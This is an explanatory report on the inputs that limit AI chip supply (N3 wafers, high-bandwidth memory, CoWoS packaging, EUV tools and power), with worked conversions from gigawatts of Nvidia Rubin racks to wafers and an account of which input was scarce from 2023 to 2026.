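# Compute scarcity and AI progress: how the limits on AI hardware shift between power, memory, cleanroom space and chipmaking tools through 2030

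## What limits the supply of AI chips, and why the limit moves

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia sells most of them, which it calls graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Contract manufacturers make the chips for all three companies. A finished chip is useless without memory, a data centre and electricity, so a shortage of any one of these limits the use of the rest. The shortage has moved from chip packaging in 2023 to power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and then to advanced processor wafers and memory in 2026.

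The industry counts AI hardware in gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI chips means enough AI servers to draw one gigawatt when running, which engineers call critical IT capacity. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, puts a current server rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt comes to somewhere between 7,000 and 8,300 racks. Cooling and electrical losses come on top and add 20 to 30%. A site with a one-gigawatt power supply therefore holds only about 0.8 gigawatts of AI chips, and anyone comparing two forecasts should check which of the two quantities each one counts. (Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. Many of the most detailed public numbers come from it, and it has a commercial interest in shortages seeming important.)

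### From silicon wafer to working server

Chip factories, called fabs, make many accelerators at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes nearly all leading accelerators, and its only rivals at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. In 2026, most new accelerators moved to N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes.

Making the wafer takes thousands of steps, most of which add or remove a thin film of material. Lithography determines where the material stays. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, to print one layer of the circuit. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the EUV tools that produce it. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in one of these tools, and an advanced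 wafer needs many passes because the circuit has many layers. Every tool used in these steps needs space in a cleanroom to operate. A cleanroom is a filtered and vibration-controlled factory floor where, by Patel's account, the air changes every three seconds.

The wafer yields logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers, delivers data too slowly for them, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it, and the largest of them holds about 57% of the market, according to market-research figures compiled by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Advanced DRAM also needs EUV tools, so the memory makers and TSMC queue for the same machines.

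Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC does about 90% of this advanced packaging, according to Akimitsu's figures.

The packaged accelerator then goes onto a board, into a server and into a rack, along with general-purpose processors and networking chips. In Nvidia's newest generation, many of these companion chips also use N3, so a gigawatt of AI chips takes more N3 wafers than the accelerators alone require. Finally, the racks need a data centre, which supplies cooling and connections, and electricity from the public grid or on-site generators.

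### The scarcest input sets the total

If every gigawatt takes a fixed amount of each input, the number of gigawatts the world can add in a year follows from one line of arithmetic:

$$G = \min_i \left( \frac{S_i}{a_i} \right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the supply of input $i$ available to AI in that year, and $a_i$ is the input coefficient, the amount of input $i$ that one gigawatt uses. The ratio $S_i/a_i$ is the input's ceiling, the most gigawatts it would allow if everything else were plentiful. The input with the lowest ceiling is the binding constraint. Economists call this a fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production function.

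A toy example, with invented numbers:

| Input | Available to AI in the year | Needed per gigawatt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 900,000 | 50,000 | 18 GW |
| Packaging | 400,000 wafers | 40,000 | 10 GW |
| Data centre capacity | 15 GW | 1 GW | 15 GW |

Output is 10 gigawatts and is limited by packaging, so doubling the supply of wafers or the number of data centres would add nothing. Doubling packaging capacity would raise its ceiling to 20 gigawatts, but output would rise only to 15, because data centres would become the limit. Doubling data centres as well would raise output to 18, where wafers would become the limit. The first doubling would therefore increase output by 50% and the second by 20%, while a third, if it went to packaging again, would add nothing.

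*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would allow about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, if there were also enough memory and packaging for them.

According to the same article, TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around its N3 capacity, since packaging lines would stand idle without wafers to package. If suppliers generally plan like this, the limits on different inputs end up close together, and several inputs look scarce at once although only one limits output. Relieving one shortage then gains very little, because the next limit is close. This may well be the situation in late 2026. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time.

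### Why the limit moves

Some inputs take far longer to expand than others. An input's lead time is the time from ordering it, or deciding to expand its supply, to having it in use. Patel estimates that data centres take under a year to build, with Amazon's fastest taking eight months, and that fabs take two to three years. SemiWiki reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, also gave two to three years for a fab, followed by another one to two years. TSMC's second fab in Arizona is consistent with his estimate. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the building was finished, that tools would go in during 2026, and that volume production would start in the second half of 2027. This schedule had been accelerated. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that an entirely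 new manufacturing process takes five to seven years from development to volume production.

Suppose the toy example also includes lead times. Buyers want 40 gigawatts a year from the start, and every supplier decides on the first day to double its capacity. Doubling takes one year for packaging, two for data centres and four for fabs. Output rises from 10 gigawatts a year to 15 after one year and 18 after two, then stays there until the new fabs open after four. There are then enough wafers for 36 gigawatts, but packaging can handle only 20, so it becomes the limit again unless packaging firms have kept expanding in the meantime.

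Lead time explains the order in which shortages end, but it alone doesn't explain why the inputs that take longest to expand weren't short from the beginning. Other industries were already using those inputs, so AI chip designers could buy some of their share. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. DRAM similarly had other users. CoWoS-type packaging and large AI data centres didn't, so suppliers had to build that capacity almost from scratch.

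AI buyers now have little N3 capacity left to take from other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures come from a proprietary model, but TSMC's accounts show a similar trend. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 22%. Once AI buyers have taken most of the capacity that others used to buy, further growth in AI chip supply will depend on new fabs.

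Suppliers also take time to notice demand and believe in it, which adds to the lead time. According to Patel, AI's needs took about a year to show up in memory prices, memory makers took another three to six months to start building, and the fabs take two years to build, for a total of more than three years. The makers had some reason for caution because they had lost money on memory in 2023.

The lead time for electricity depends on whether data centres draw it from the grid or generate it on site. Akimitsu cites a wait of about five years for a typical new power plant to connect to the US grid, and four to eight years to build a transmission line. By that measure, adding power takes longer than building a fab. Patel's view that power can be added quickly depends on data centres generating their own with gas engines, turbines or fuel cells. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much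 of the new capacity can use on-site generation.

### Yearly additions and the installed base

The minimum rule gives the number of chips added in a year. The installed base is all AI chips in service at a given time, which equals last year's base plus additions minus retirements. Annual additions and the installed base can grow at very different rates, and people often quote one as if it were the other.

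If a limit holds yearly additions of compute flat, the total still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. By Patel's figures, OpenAI's compute went from 0.6 gigawatts to 2 during 2025, and was heading for 6 by the end of 2026 and 12 by the end of 2027. (Elsewhere in the same interview he gives 10 for the end of 2027, so these figures are rough.) The yearly additions rise from 1.4 gigawatts to 4 and then 6, but the total multiplies by 3.3, then by 3, then by 2. If OpenAI kept adding 6 gigawatts a year after 2027, its total would grow by 50% in 2028 and 33% in 2029.

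ASML makes about 70 EUV chipmaking tools a year, while Patel counts 250 to 300 already in fabs. How many chips the industry can make each year depends on all the tools in place, so a drop in ASML's production would slow the growth of chip output long before it reduced output itself.

### Where the rule bends

The assumption of fixed proportions is a simplification. Buyers can substitute one input for another, and high prices can bring in supply that did not seem to exist.

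The limit on packaging is higher than TSMC's CoWoS capacity alone would imply. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's customers can send work to outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor, and that Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival method from Intel for some of their chips. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, which adds some N3 wafer capacity sooner than a new fab could.

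The second effect is visible in spending. TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and is adding three more N3 fabs. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV tools. Most of this money buys output for 2028 and later, so it will raise supply more at the end of the decade than in 2026 and 2027. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion plans, but those plans may still be too small to meet demand. Wei had said in June that demand exceeded what TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

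How far price can help depends partly on how much of the total cost an input makes up. Akimitsu gives the standard result. If $C$ is the cost of the product, $p_i$ the price of an input and $\theta_i$ the input's share of the cost, then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by about 1%, so buyers hardly notice and keep buying. If alternatives exist, as with on-site power, buyers pay the higher price and the shortage eases. If there is only one supplier and it cannot expand quickly, as with EUV tools, the higher price adds almost no supply for years, and the shortage stops production however cheap the input was. An input with a low share of cost can therefore still limit production, so each limit needs to be checked separately for substitutes and for how much supply responds to price.

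### From inputs to a forecast

Forecasting AI compute to 2030 with this rule takes five steps. The forecaster first works out how much of each input a gigawatt of AI chips needs; for Nvidia's Rubin generation, for example, Patel gives about 55,000 N3 wafers. The second step is to identify which input limits supply today from prices, order books and idle equipment, to check that the per-gigawatt figures are roughly right. The third is to estimate a ceiling for each input in each year from 2026 to 2030, allowing for substitution and for extra supply that high prices can bring in time. The fourth is to take the lowest ceiling in each year and add up the yearly additions to get the installed base. The last is to account for improvements in chips when interpreting the result. A gigawatt of 2030 chips will do more calculation than a gigawatt of 2026 chips, so growth in gigawatts understates growth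 in computing power.

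## Converting a gigawatt of AI chips into wafers, memory and machine time

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from TSMC's older 5-nanometre family and 170,000 DRAM wafers, and that printing them all takes about 2 million EUV passes. He measures the gigawatt as critical IT capacity.

### From wafers to EUV tools

An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. The N3 wafers therefore account for

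$$55{,}000 \times 20 = 1.1 \text{ million passes}$$

Patel doesn't split the remaining 0.9 million EUV passes between 5-nanometre logic and memory. If a 5-nanometre wafer needs at most 20 passes, those wafers take no more than 0.12 million. That leaves about 0.8 to 0.9 million for DRAM, or roughly five passes per DRAM wafer. On these numbers, memory uses around 40% of the EUV time needed for a gigawatt of AI chips.

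Patel assumes that an EUV tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

so 2 million passes take about 3.4 tools (he says three and a half). The unit here is a tool working for a year. Since the tools last for many years, 3.4 of them can supply one gigawatt of new chips every year.

The result depends on the assumed throughput of 75 wafers an hour. Patel gives no source for this figure and says he ignores improvements in the tools to keep the calculation simple. At 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need 2.5 tools. The number of EUV layers also varies within the N3 family. Chiam and colleagues note that N3E, the version most customers adopted, has far fewer than the original N3B.

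### How many chips a gigawatt holds

To check the wafer figures, one first has to know how many GPUs a gigawatt of Rubin contains. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly as a complete rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, it holds 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors called Vera and 36 switch chips that connect the GPUs, and it draws 180 to 220 kilowatts. (Hashrate Index, an industry site, gives 190 to 230.) A gigawatt is then about 4,500 to 5,600 racks, or 330,000 to 400,000 GPUs. At 200 kilowatts it is 5,000 racks and 360,000 GPUs. (Racks of the previous generation, Blackwell, draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt holds more of them.)

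Most of the spread for Rubin comes from a software setting. Operators can run each GPU at up to 2,300 watts for the most performance, or at 1,800 watts for the most performance per watt. Chu and colleagues estimate that the higher setting raises the rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. An operator using the lower setting fits about a fifth more GPUs into the same gigawatt, and so needs about a fifth more wafers and memory.

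### Testing the N3 figure

Dividing 360,000 GPUs by 55,000 wafers gives 6.5 GPUs per wafer. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would gain 0.7 million GPUs from a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers. That quarter is about 109,000 wafers, which gives 6.4 GPUs per wafer. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement shows that the firm's figures are consistent but doesn't independently confirm the ratio.

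A count from the chip's dimensions gives a much higher ratio. A Rubin GPU has two main dies, each about as large as a lithography tool can print in one exposure, which is 26 by 33 mm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a description of how the organisation converts chip sales into wafers, allows for a 3 mm unusable edge on each wafer. Within that edge, 64 whole dies of this size fit on a grid. Epoch AI's formula then comes to

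$$W = \frac{N \times n}{D \times y_d \times y_p}$$

where $W$ is the number of wafers, $N$ the number of GPUs, $n$ the dies per GPU, $D$ the dies that fit on a wafer, $y_d$ the share of dies that work and $y_p$ the share that survive packaging. Epoch AI puts $y_d$ at 50 to 85% for advanced processes. With 67.5%, the middle of this range, a wafer yields 43 working dies, enough for 21 GPUs before packaging losses. That is more than three times the SemiAnalysis ratio.

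The other N3 chips in the system explain part of the gap. The Vera processor has a full-size N3 die, and the 36 switch chips are also on N3, as are smaller chips such as Vera's input and output chiplets and the signal processors in the optical links. The table below includes all of them. It treats the switch chip as a full-size die, which probably overstates its size, and leaves out packaging losses, which would add a few per cent. For the smaller chips, the middle and right-hand columns add my guesses of half a die and a whole die per GPU, respectively.

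| | Fewest wafers | Middle | Most wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks per gigawatt | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Full-size N3 dies per rack | 216 | 252 | 288 |
| Working dies per wafer | 54 | 43 | 32 |
| N3 wafers per gigawatt | 18,000 | 29,000 | 50,000 |

The middle of the count's range is about half of Patel's figure, which lies just above the top of the range. His own rule of thumb also gives a lower figure. He says AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimetre of die, so a gigawatt would take at most a billion square millimetres, or 18,000 wafers if every die works and 27,000 at a yield of 67.5%.

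The 55,000 figure is consistent with 5,000 racks only if about 30 to 40% of dies are usable. A yield that low is possible for a large new chip in its first months, though it is below the range Epoch AI considers typical. SemiAnalysis may also be counting more N3 silicon outside the rack, or wafers that fill the production line before the first chips come out. Patel gives neither a yield nor a list of chips, so the gap remains unexplained.

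The higher figure, 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, is still worth keeping because it fits estimates of new AI capacity much better. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate that TSMC shipped 385,000 to 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC only held that rate through 2026, and AI took just under 60% as Chiam and colleagues expect, AI would get about 0.9 million wafers. These would make 31 gigawatts of chips at 29,000 wafers per gigawatt, and 16 or 17 at 55,000. Patel puts the world's additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year, and N3 chips make up only part of the 2026 total, because a large part is Blackwell, which doesn't use N3 for its GPUs. The check is rough, since Google's and Amazon's chips need different numbers of wafers per gigawatt and wafers finished late in 2026 will only reach data centres in 2027. It also relies on SemiAnalysis for two of its inputs.

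A reasonable central value for Rubin in 2026 is 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, but the true figure is more likely to be well below that than well above it. It should also fall as yields improve, with a rise from 50% to 85% cutting it by about 40%.

### What the DRAM figure covers

Patel doesn't say whether his 170,000 DRAM wafers are for HBM alone or also for the server memory attached to the Vera processors. The difference matters, because the server memory is the larger of the two in gigabytes. Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM, which comes to 104 million GB per gigawatt. Each Vera processor has between 1,024 and 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, which adds another 184 to 276 million. (At the larger size, a rack holds 74.7 terabytes in total, the figure reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*.)

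The number of wafers needed for HBM can be estimated from the size of its dies. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of 36 GB, and if each stack has twelve memory dies, a gigawatt needs about 35 million dies. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm, at which roughly 500 dies fit on a wafer. The HBM would then take 69,000 wafers if every die survived. Memory makers lose dies in manufacture and in stacking, and if we assume that 65% survive, the total is about 106,000 wafers. Patel says that the newest stacks may be up to 13 mm wide, which would raise the total to about 127,000. HBM alone would reach 170,000 wafers only if fewer than half the dies survived.

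Server memory can account for the difference. An HBM wafer holds a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so on the same assumptions an ordinary wafer yields 2,900 to 3,900 GB. The server memory then takes 47,000 to 95,000 wafers, and HBM and server memory together take 150,000 to 200,000. Patel's figure most likely covers both, with HBM making up around 60%. It probably doesn't cover the many ordinary servers that AI data centres also need to prepare data and run software tools.

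### How the coefficients change between generations

Blackwell and Rubin racks hold the same number of GPUs, but a Rubin rack draws about 50% more power. A gigawatt of Rubin therefore contains fewer GPUs than a gigawatt of Blackwell, and less HBM than a gigawatt of the GB300, the later Blackwell version. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each rack power range and the largest server memory for Rubin.

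| | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power | 130 kW | 130 kW | 200 kW |
| GPUs per gigawatt | 554,000 | 554,000 | 360,000 |
| HBM per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM per gigawatt | 106 million GB | 160 million GB | 104 million GB |
| Server memory per gigawatt | 142 million GB | 142 million GB | 276 million GB |

Counted in ordinary DRAM wafers, a gigawatt of Rubin needs about a tenth more memory than a gigawatt of GB300, although the HBM row alone would imply that Rubin relieves the pressure on memory. The total rises because Rubin's HBM4 takes almost four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, compared with about three times for the previous type of HBM, and because server memory per gigawatt nearly doubles.

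The next step is likely to be larger. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, to carry about four times as much HBM per GPU. It will also have four main dies instead of two. If its power roughly doubles with the number of dies, HBM per gigawatt will also double, and the DRAM coefficient will be closer to 280,000 wafers than 170,000. A forecast that keeps the coefficient at its 2026 value would then overstate how many gigawatts memory makers can support later in the decade.

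Other companies' chips need separate coefficients. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the wafers for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs would make 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, or about 14 TPUs per wafer. A gigawatt holds more chips if each draws less power, so getting more TPUs from each wafer doesn't necessarily mean that a gigawatt of them needs fewer wafers.

Wafers per gigawatt can also fall without any gain in computing. Patel suggests that chipmakers could use more elaborate cooling to push chips from one watt per square millimetre to two, but would get perhaps only 20% more performance from each wafer. This would halve the die area in a gigawatt.

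### Values for the worked example

The two main dies and eight memory stacks of a Rubin GPU cover about 2,700 square millimetres, and the small chiplets bring the total closer to 3,000. About twelve such packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. If 94% of them work, packaging 360,000 GPUs takes about 32,000 CoWoS wafers.

| Needed for one gigawatt of Rubin | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 30,000 | 55,000 | 60,000 |
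| 5-nanometre wafers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 25,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| DRAM wafers, HBM and server memory | 140,000 | 170,000 | 220,000 |
| EUV passes | 1.4 million | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| EUV tools working for a year | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Power supply to the site | 1.2 GW | 1.25 GW | 1.3 GW |

The low N3 value is the midpoint of the die-count range, and the high value is Patel's figure adjusted for GPUs that run at 1,800 watts. For DRAM, the low value assumes that 75% of dies survive and servers have the smaller memory, while the high value assumes wider HBM stacks and the larger memory. The EUV rows are calculated from the wafer rows, assuming 20 passes per logic wafer and five per DRAM wafer. All three columns use Patel's throughput, and allowing for faster or slower tools would widen the EUV range considerably.

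These values describe Rubin, but the 2026 mix still contains more Blackwell than Rubin, so assuming 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt for everything built in 2026 would make N3 look scarcer than it is.

### Common errors in the conversion

A one-gigawatt site holds about 320,000 GPUs set to draw 1,800 watts each. Dividing a gigawatt by 1,800 watts gives 556,000, but the rack draws 2,500 watts per GPU because the processors, switches and memory also need power, and cooling and electrical losses bring the total to about 3,100. Leaving out this extra power is the most serious mistake in the conversion. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) measures performance per "all-in utility megawatt", which is the power supplied to the site, including cooling and losses. It assumes the same overhead for all liquid-cooled chips, although Rubin can run on coolant at 45°C, so some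 sites could do without chillers.

Equipment ratings cause a similar problem because they can exceed the power a rack draws. Nvidia's reference rack has four power shelves of 110 kilowatts each, or 440 kilowatts in total, because the design includes spare capacity. The rack draws at most 220 kilowatts, and its average over a year will be lower. Chip counts should use the maximum draw, since the site must be able to supply it, but estimates of electricity consumption should use the average.

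Forecasters also mix up GPUs and dies. Nvidia first called the Rubin rack NVL144, counting each of the two main dies in a package as a GPU, then renamed it NVL72 in December 2025. Older documents may therefore list twice as many GPUs for the same hardware.

Supply figures are usually rates, so the period they cover matters. At Patel's ratio, seven EUV tools allow two gigawatts of new chips a year, or ten over five years. Packaging capacity is often quoted as a monthly rate at the end of the year. Epoch AI collects estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by twelve gives about 1.2 million wafers for 2026, but if capacity grows steadily between the two dates, the year's output is about 1.02 million.

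Finally, AI chips often start running in a later year than their wafers were made. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Installation takes more time, so wafers finished in the last quarter of one year mostly become working capacity in the next.

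## Telling which input is scarce: the record from 2023 to 2026

An input limits the supply of AI chips if a little more of it would lead to more chips. Nobody outside the supply chain can test this directly, so forecasters look for indirect signs, such as idle factories, stock waiting for a later production step, AI's share of an input, long order backlogs and high prices. All of these can mislead, as examples from the shortages since 2023 show.

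### Idle lines and waiting stock: CoWoS in 2023

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". The logic dies and HBM stacks are joined by an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that TSMC mounts on a substrate, which connects to the circuit board. The wiring has to be dense because each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, 16 times as many as a module of ordinary server memory (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). The interposer also has to be larger than a lithography tool can print in one exposure, so TSMC prints it in several adjoining exposures. At 100 microns thick, a large interposer can crack. A newer version, CoWoS-L, replaces most of the silicon with a cheaper material and embeds small silicon bridges where dies need to connect.

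In July 2023, Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, was sold out until the first quarter of 2024. The waiting list showed that finished chips were scarce, but not which input was limiting supply. Two facts ruled out processor wafers as the bottleneck. TSMC's 5-nanometre lines were running below 70% of capacity because demand for phones and PCs had slumped, and the H100 used a version of the same process. Nvidia had also ordered many more H100 wafers than TSMC could package, so TSMC stored them almost finished, in what the industry calls a die bank, until packaging caught up.

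Idle capacity is the most conclusive sign of which input is scarce. If buyers want more chips but leave wafer lines idle, something other than wafers must be limiting them. Stock waiting to be used is nearly as conclusive, though in this case it also built up because Nvidia got somewhat better prices by filling TSMC's idle lines early. Stock can also build up for reasons unrelated to a shortage. TSMC's inventory rose by seven days to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was starting 2-nanometre production.

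It was harder to tell whether CoWoS or HBM was scarcer. Patel and colleagues call CoWoS the real bottleneck, and they quote Wei saying that a customer had just phoned to ask for a big increase in packaging. But they also report that HBM was in limited supply, with SK Hynix making over 95% of the newest type, and that AI had used up the slack in both inputs by the first quarter. They report neither HBM stacks piling up at TSMC, which would have shown that CoWoS was the limit, nor idle packaging lines, which would have shown that HBM was.

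Packaging capacity then grew quickly. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC had a head start because in June 2023 it opened a large packaging fab with cleanroom space for perhaps a million wafers a year once equipped. It could also use some equipment from its phone-chip packaging lines, which had spare capacity.

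### AI's share of supply: Epoch AI's accounts for 2025

SemiAnalysis describes power and data centres as the next limit after packaging, while Epoch AI concludes that CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. These views are compatible, because Epoch AI studies how many chips the industry could make, and a power shortage limits how many it can switch on. Epoch AI's analysis covers three components and leaves out data centres, so it couldn't have detected a shortage of sites or electricity.

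Epoch AI estimates how much of each component the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used. In simplified form, their share of component $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_c (N_c + \Delta I_c)\, b_{i,c}}{S_i}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of chips of type $c$ sold in the year, $\Delta I_c$ is the increase in unsold and half-finished chips, $b_{i,c}$ is the amount of component $i$ in each chip after allowing for manufacturing losses, and $S_i$ is the world's supply of the component. Because factories make components well before anyone sells the chip, Epoch AI takes $S_i$ from an earlier twelve months and not from calendar 2025.

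| | How Epoch AI measures supply | Supply for chips sold in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | Micron's estimate of the market | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS | Estimated capacity of TSMC's lines | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

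The time lag matters most for an input whose supply is growing fast. Using calendar 2025 supply instead of the lagged supply would give a total of about 645,000 CoWoS wafers, and would reduce a 90% share to 84%.

The shares also have different denominators. The CoWoS share is a fraction of capacity, so a figure above 90% implies that the lines were almost full. The HBM and logic shares are fractions of what suppliers sold, so they don't show whether any lines were idle. In principle, AI designers could buy 90% of all HBM sold while memory makers had spare capacity. There is little sign of spare HBM capacity in 2025, but the share alone can't establish that.

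A high AI share of an input's supply doesn't prove that the input limits output. A cooling plate designed for one model of AI server has an AI share of 100% even when the warehouse is full of them. But when the share is high, AI buyers can't get much more by outbidding other customers, so their supply can grow only about as fast as the total.

A low share doesn't prove that an input is plentiful either. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, management described both wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, in a year when AI used about 12% of advanced logic wafers. The wafer lines were busy with other customers' chips. AI designers could have doubled their wafer supply by taking about one in seven of those customers' wafers, but no reallocation could have doubled their supply of CoWoS packaging.

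In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM that the four designers didn't use rose to about 38%, as Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled HBM ahead of US export controls. AI demand was as strong as before, but more of it came from firms that Epoch AI doesn't track, so the rise wasn't a sign of spare supply.

### How far to trust the 2025 figures

Most of the quantities in the formula are estimates, so Epoch AI sets a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each uncertain one, such as a yield or a wafer price. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from these ranges 10,000 times and recalculates the shares each time. Epoch AI reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. In its annual results for 2025, the four designers use more HBM than the world made in about 5% of draws, and more CoWoS than the world made in almost none.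 Such draws are impossible, so their rarity is a mild check that the estimates of use and supply are consistent.

The simulation can't correct an error that affects every draw. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices, and an error in those prices changes the shares of all three components together. Epoch AI counts no inventory for Google and Amazon in the 2025 estimate, which probably makes their use look too small. It reports that its annual results agree with those of several analysts, including SemiWiki and TrendForce. Those two firms supplied the CoWoS capacity figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the packaging results than for the other components.

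Even if the 12% were off by a factor of two, AI's share of logic would still have been far below its share of packaging, so none of this changes the main finding. But the accounts can't show whether CoWoS or HBM was scarcer, because AI's shares of both are above 90% and the gap between them is within the error.

### The move to N3 in 2026

AI designers lost the slack they had in logic supply when they all moved to the same process, N3. Nvidia moved from a 5-nanometre process to N3 with Rubin, and Amazon did so with Trainium3. Google and AMD had moved slightly earlier, and Meta is following with smaller volumes. Chiam and colleagues include the companion processors and networking chips in their estimates of AI's share of N3 output.

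They also expect TSMC to run N3 above 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. Utilization can exceed 100% because it is measured against the lines' rated capacity, and TSMC can move some production steps to other fabs. In 2023, lines of the previous generation ran below 70%, and the contrast is the best evidence that the limit has moved to wafers. TSMC lacks the cleanroom space to install more tools.

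Phones are the main remaining source of extra N3 wafers. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, moving 5% of the 437,000 wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI would add 0.4 gigawatts of chips. Moving a quarter, which Chiam and colleagues treat as an extreme scenario, would add 2 gigawatts, and moving all of them would add about 8. Phone makers had placed their orders expecting slight growth, but higher memory prices were raising phone prices, and by March SemiAnalysis expected phone sales to fall by 10% or more. If phone makers cut their N3 orders by 10 to 15%, AI would gain 0.8 to 1.2 gigawatts, which is useful but small compared with the 16 or 17 gigawatts from AI's existing share of N3 wafers.

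The share figures also suggest that this source of wafers will soon run out. If AI's share of N3 output rises from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, AI gets about 45% more wafers even if TSMC's N3 output doesn't grow. Taking the remaining 14% would add only 16% more. Part of the 2027 increase would happen without any shortage, since phone makers already planned to move their best chips to 2-nanometre processes.

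TSMC's accounts are consistent with this shift. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that N3 brought in 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the 5-nanometre family 36%. By the third quarter, N3 was at 33% and the 5-nanometre family at 28%. Total revenue was also growing, so N3 revenue rose roughly 28% between the second and third quarters alone. Most of this increase probably came from extra wafers, though some may have come from pricing or the timing of shipments. An input can be the binding constraint even while its supply is growing fast, if demand grows faster.

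### Why packaging looked short again

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing". Four months later, an analyst on TSMC's investor call asked Wei about EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel. Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That reason makes sense only if packaging was limiting wafer sales. But later in the same call, when another analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and more advanced chips was 30 to 50% above supply, Wei declined to give a number and said the gap was very big.

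One explanation is that TSMC keeps its wafer and packaging capacity closely matched. It plans packaging around its wafer supply and, according to Wei, moves money between the two depending on which is the bottleneck. (Some of the money has lately gone to chip testers, which have also run short.) If wafer output rises slightly faster than planned, as it may have done in mid-2026, packaging becomes the limit for a while.

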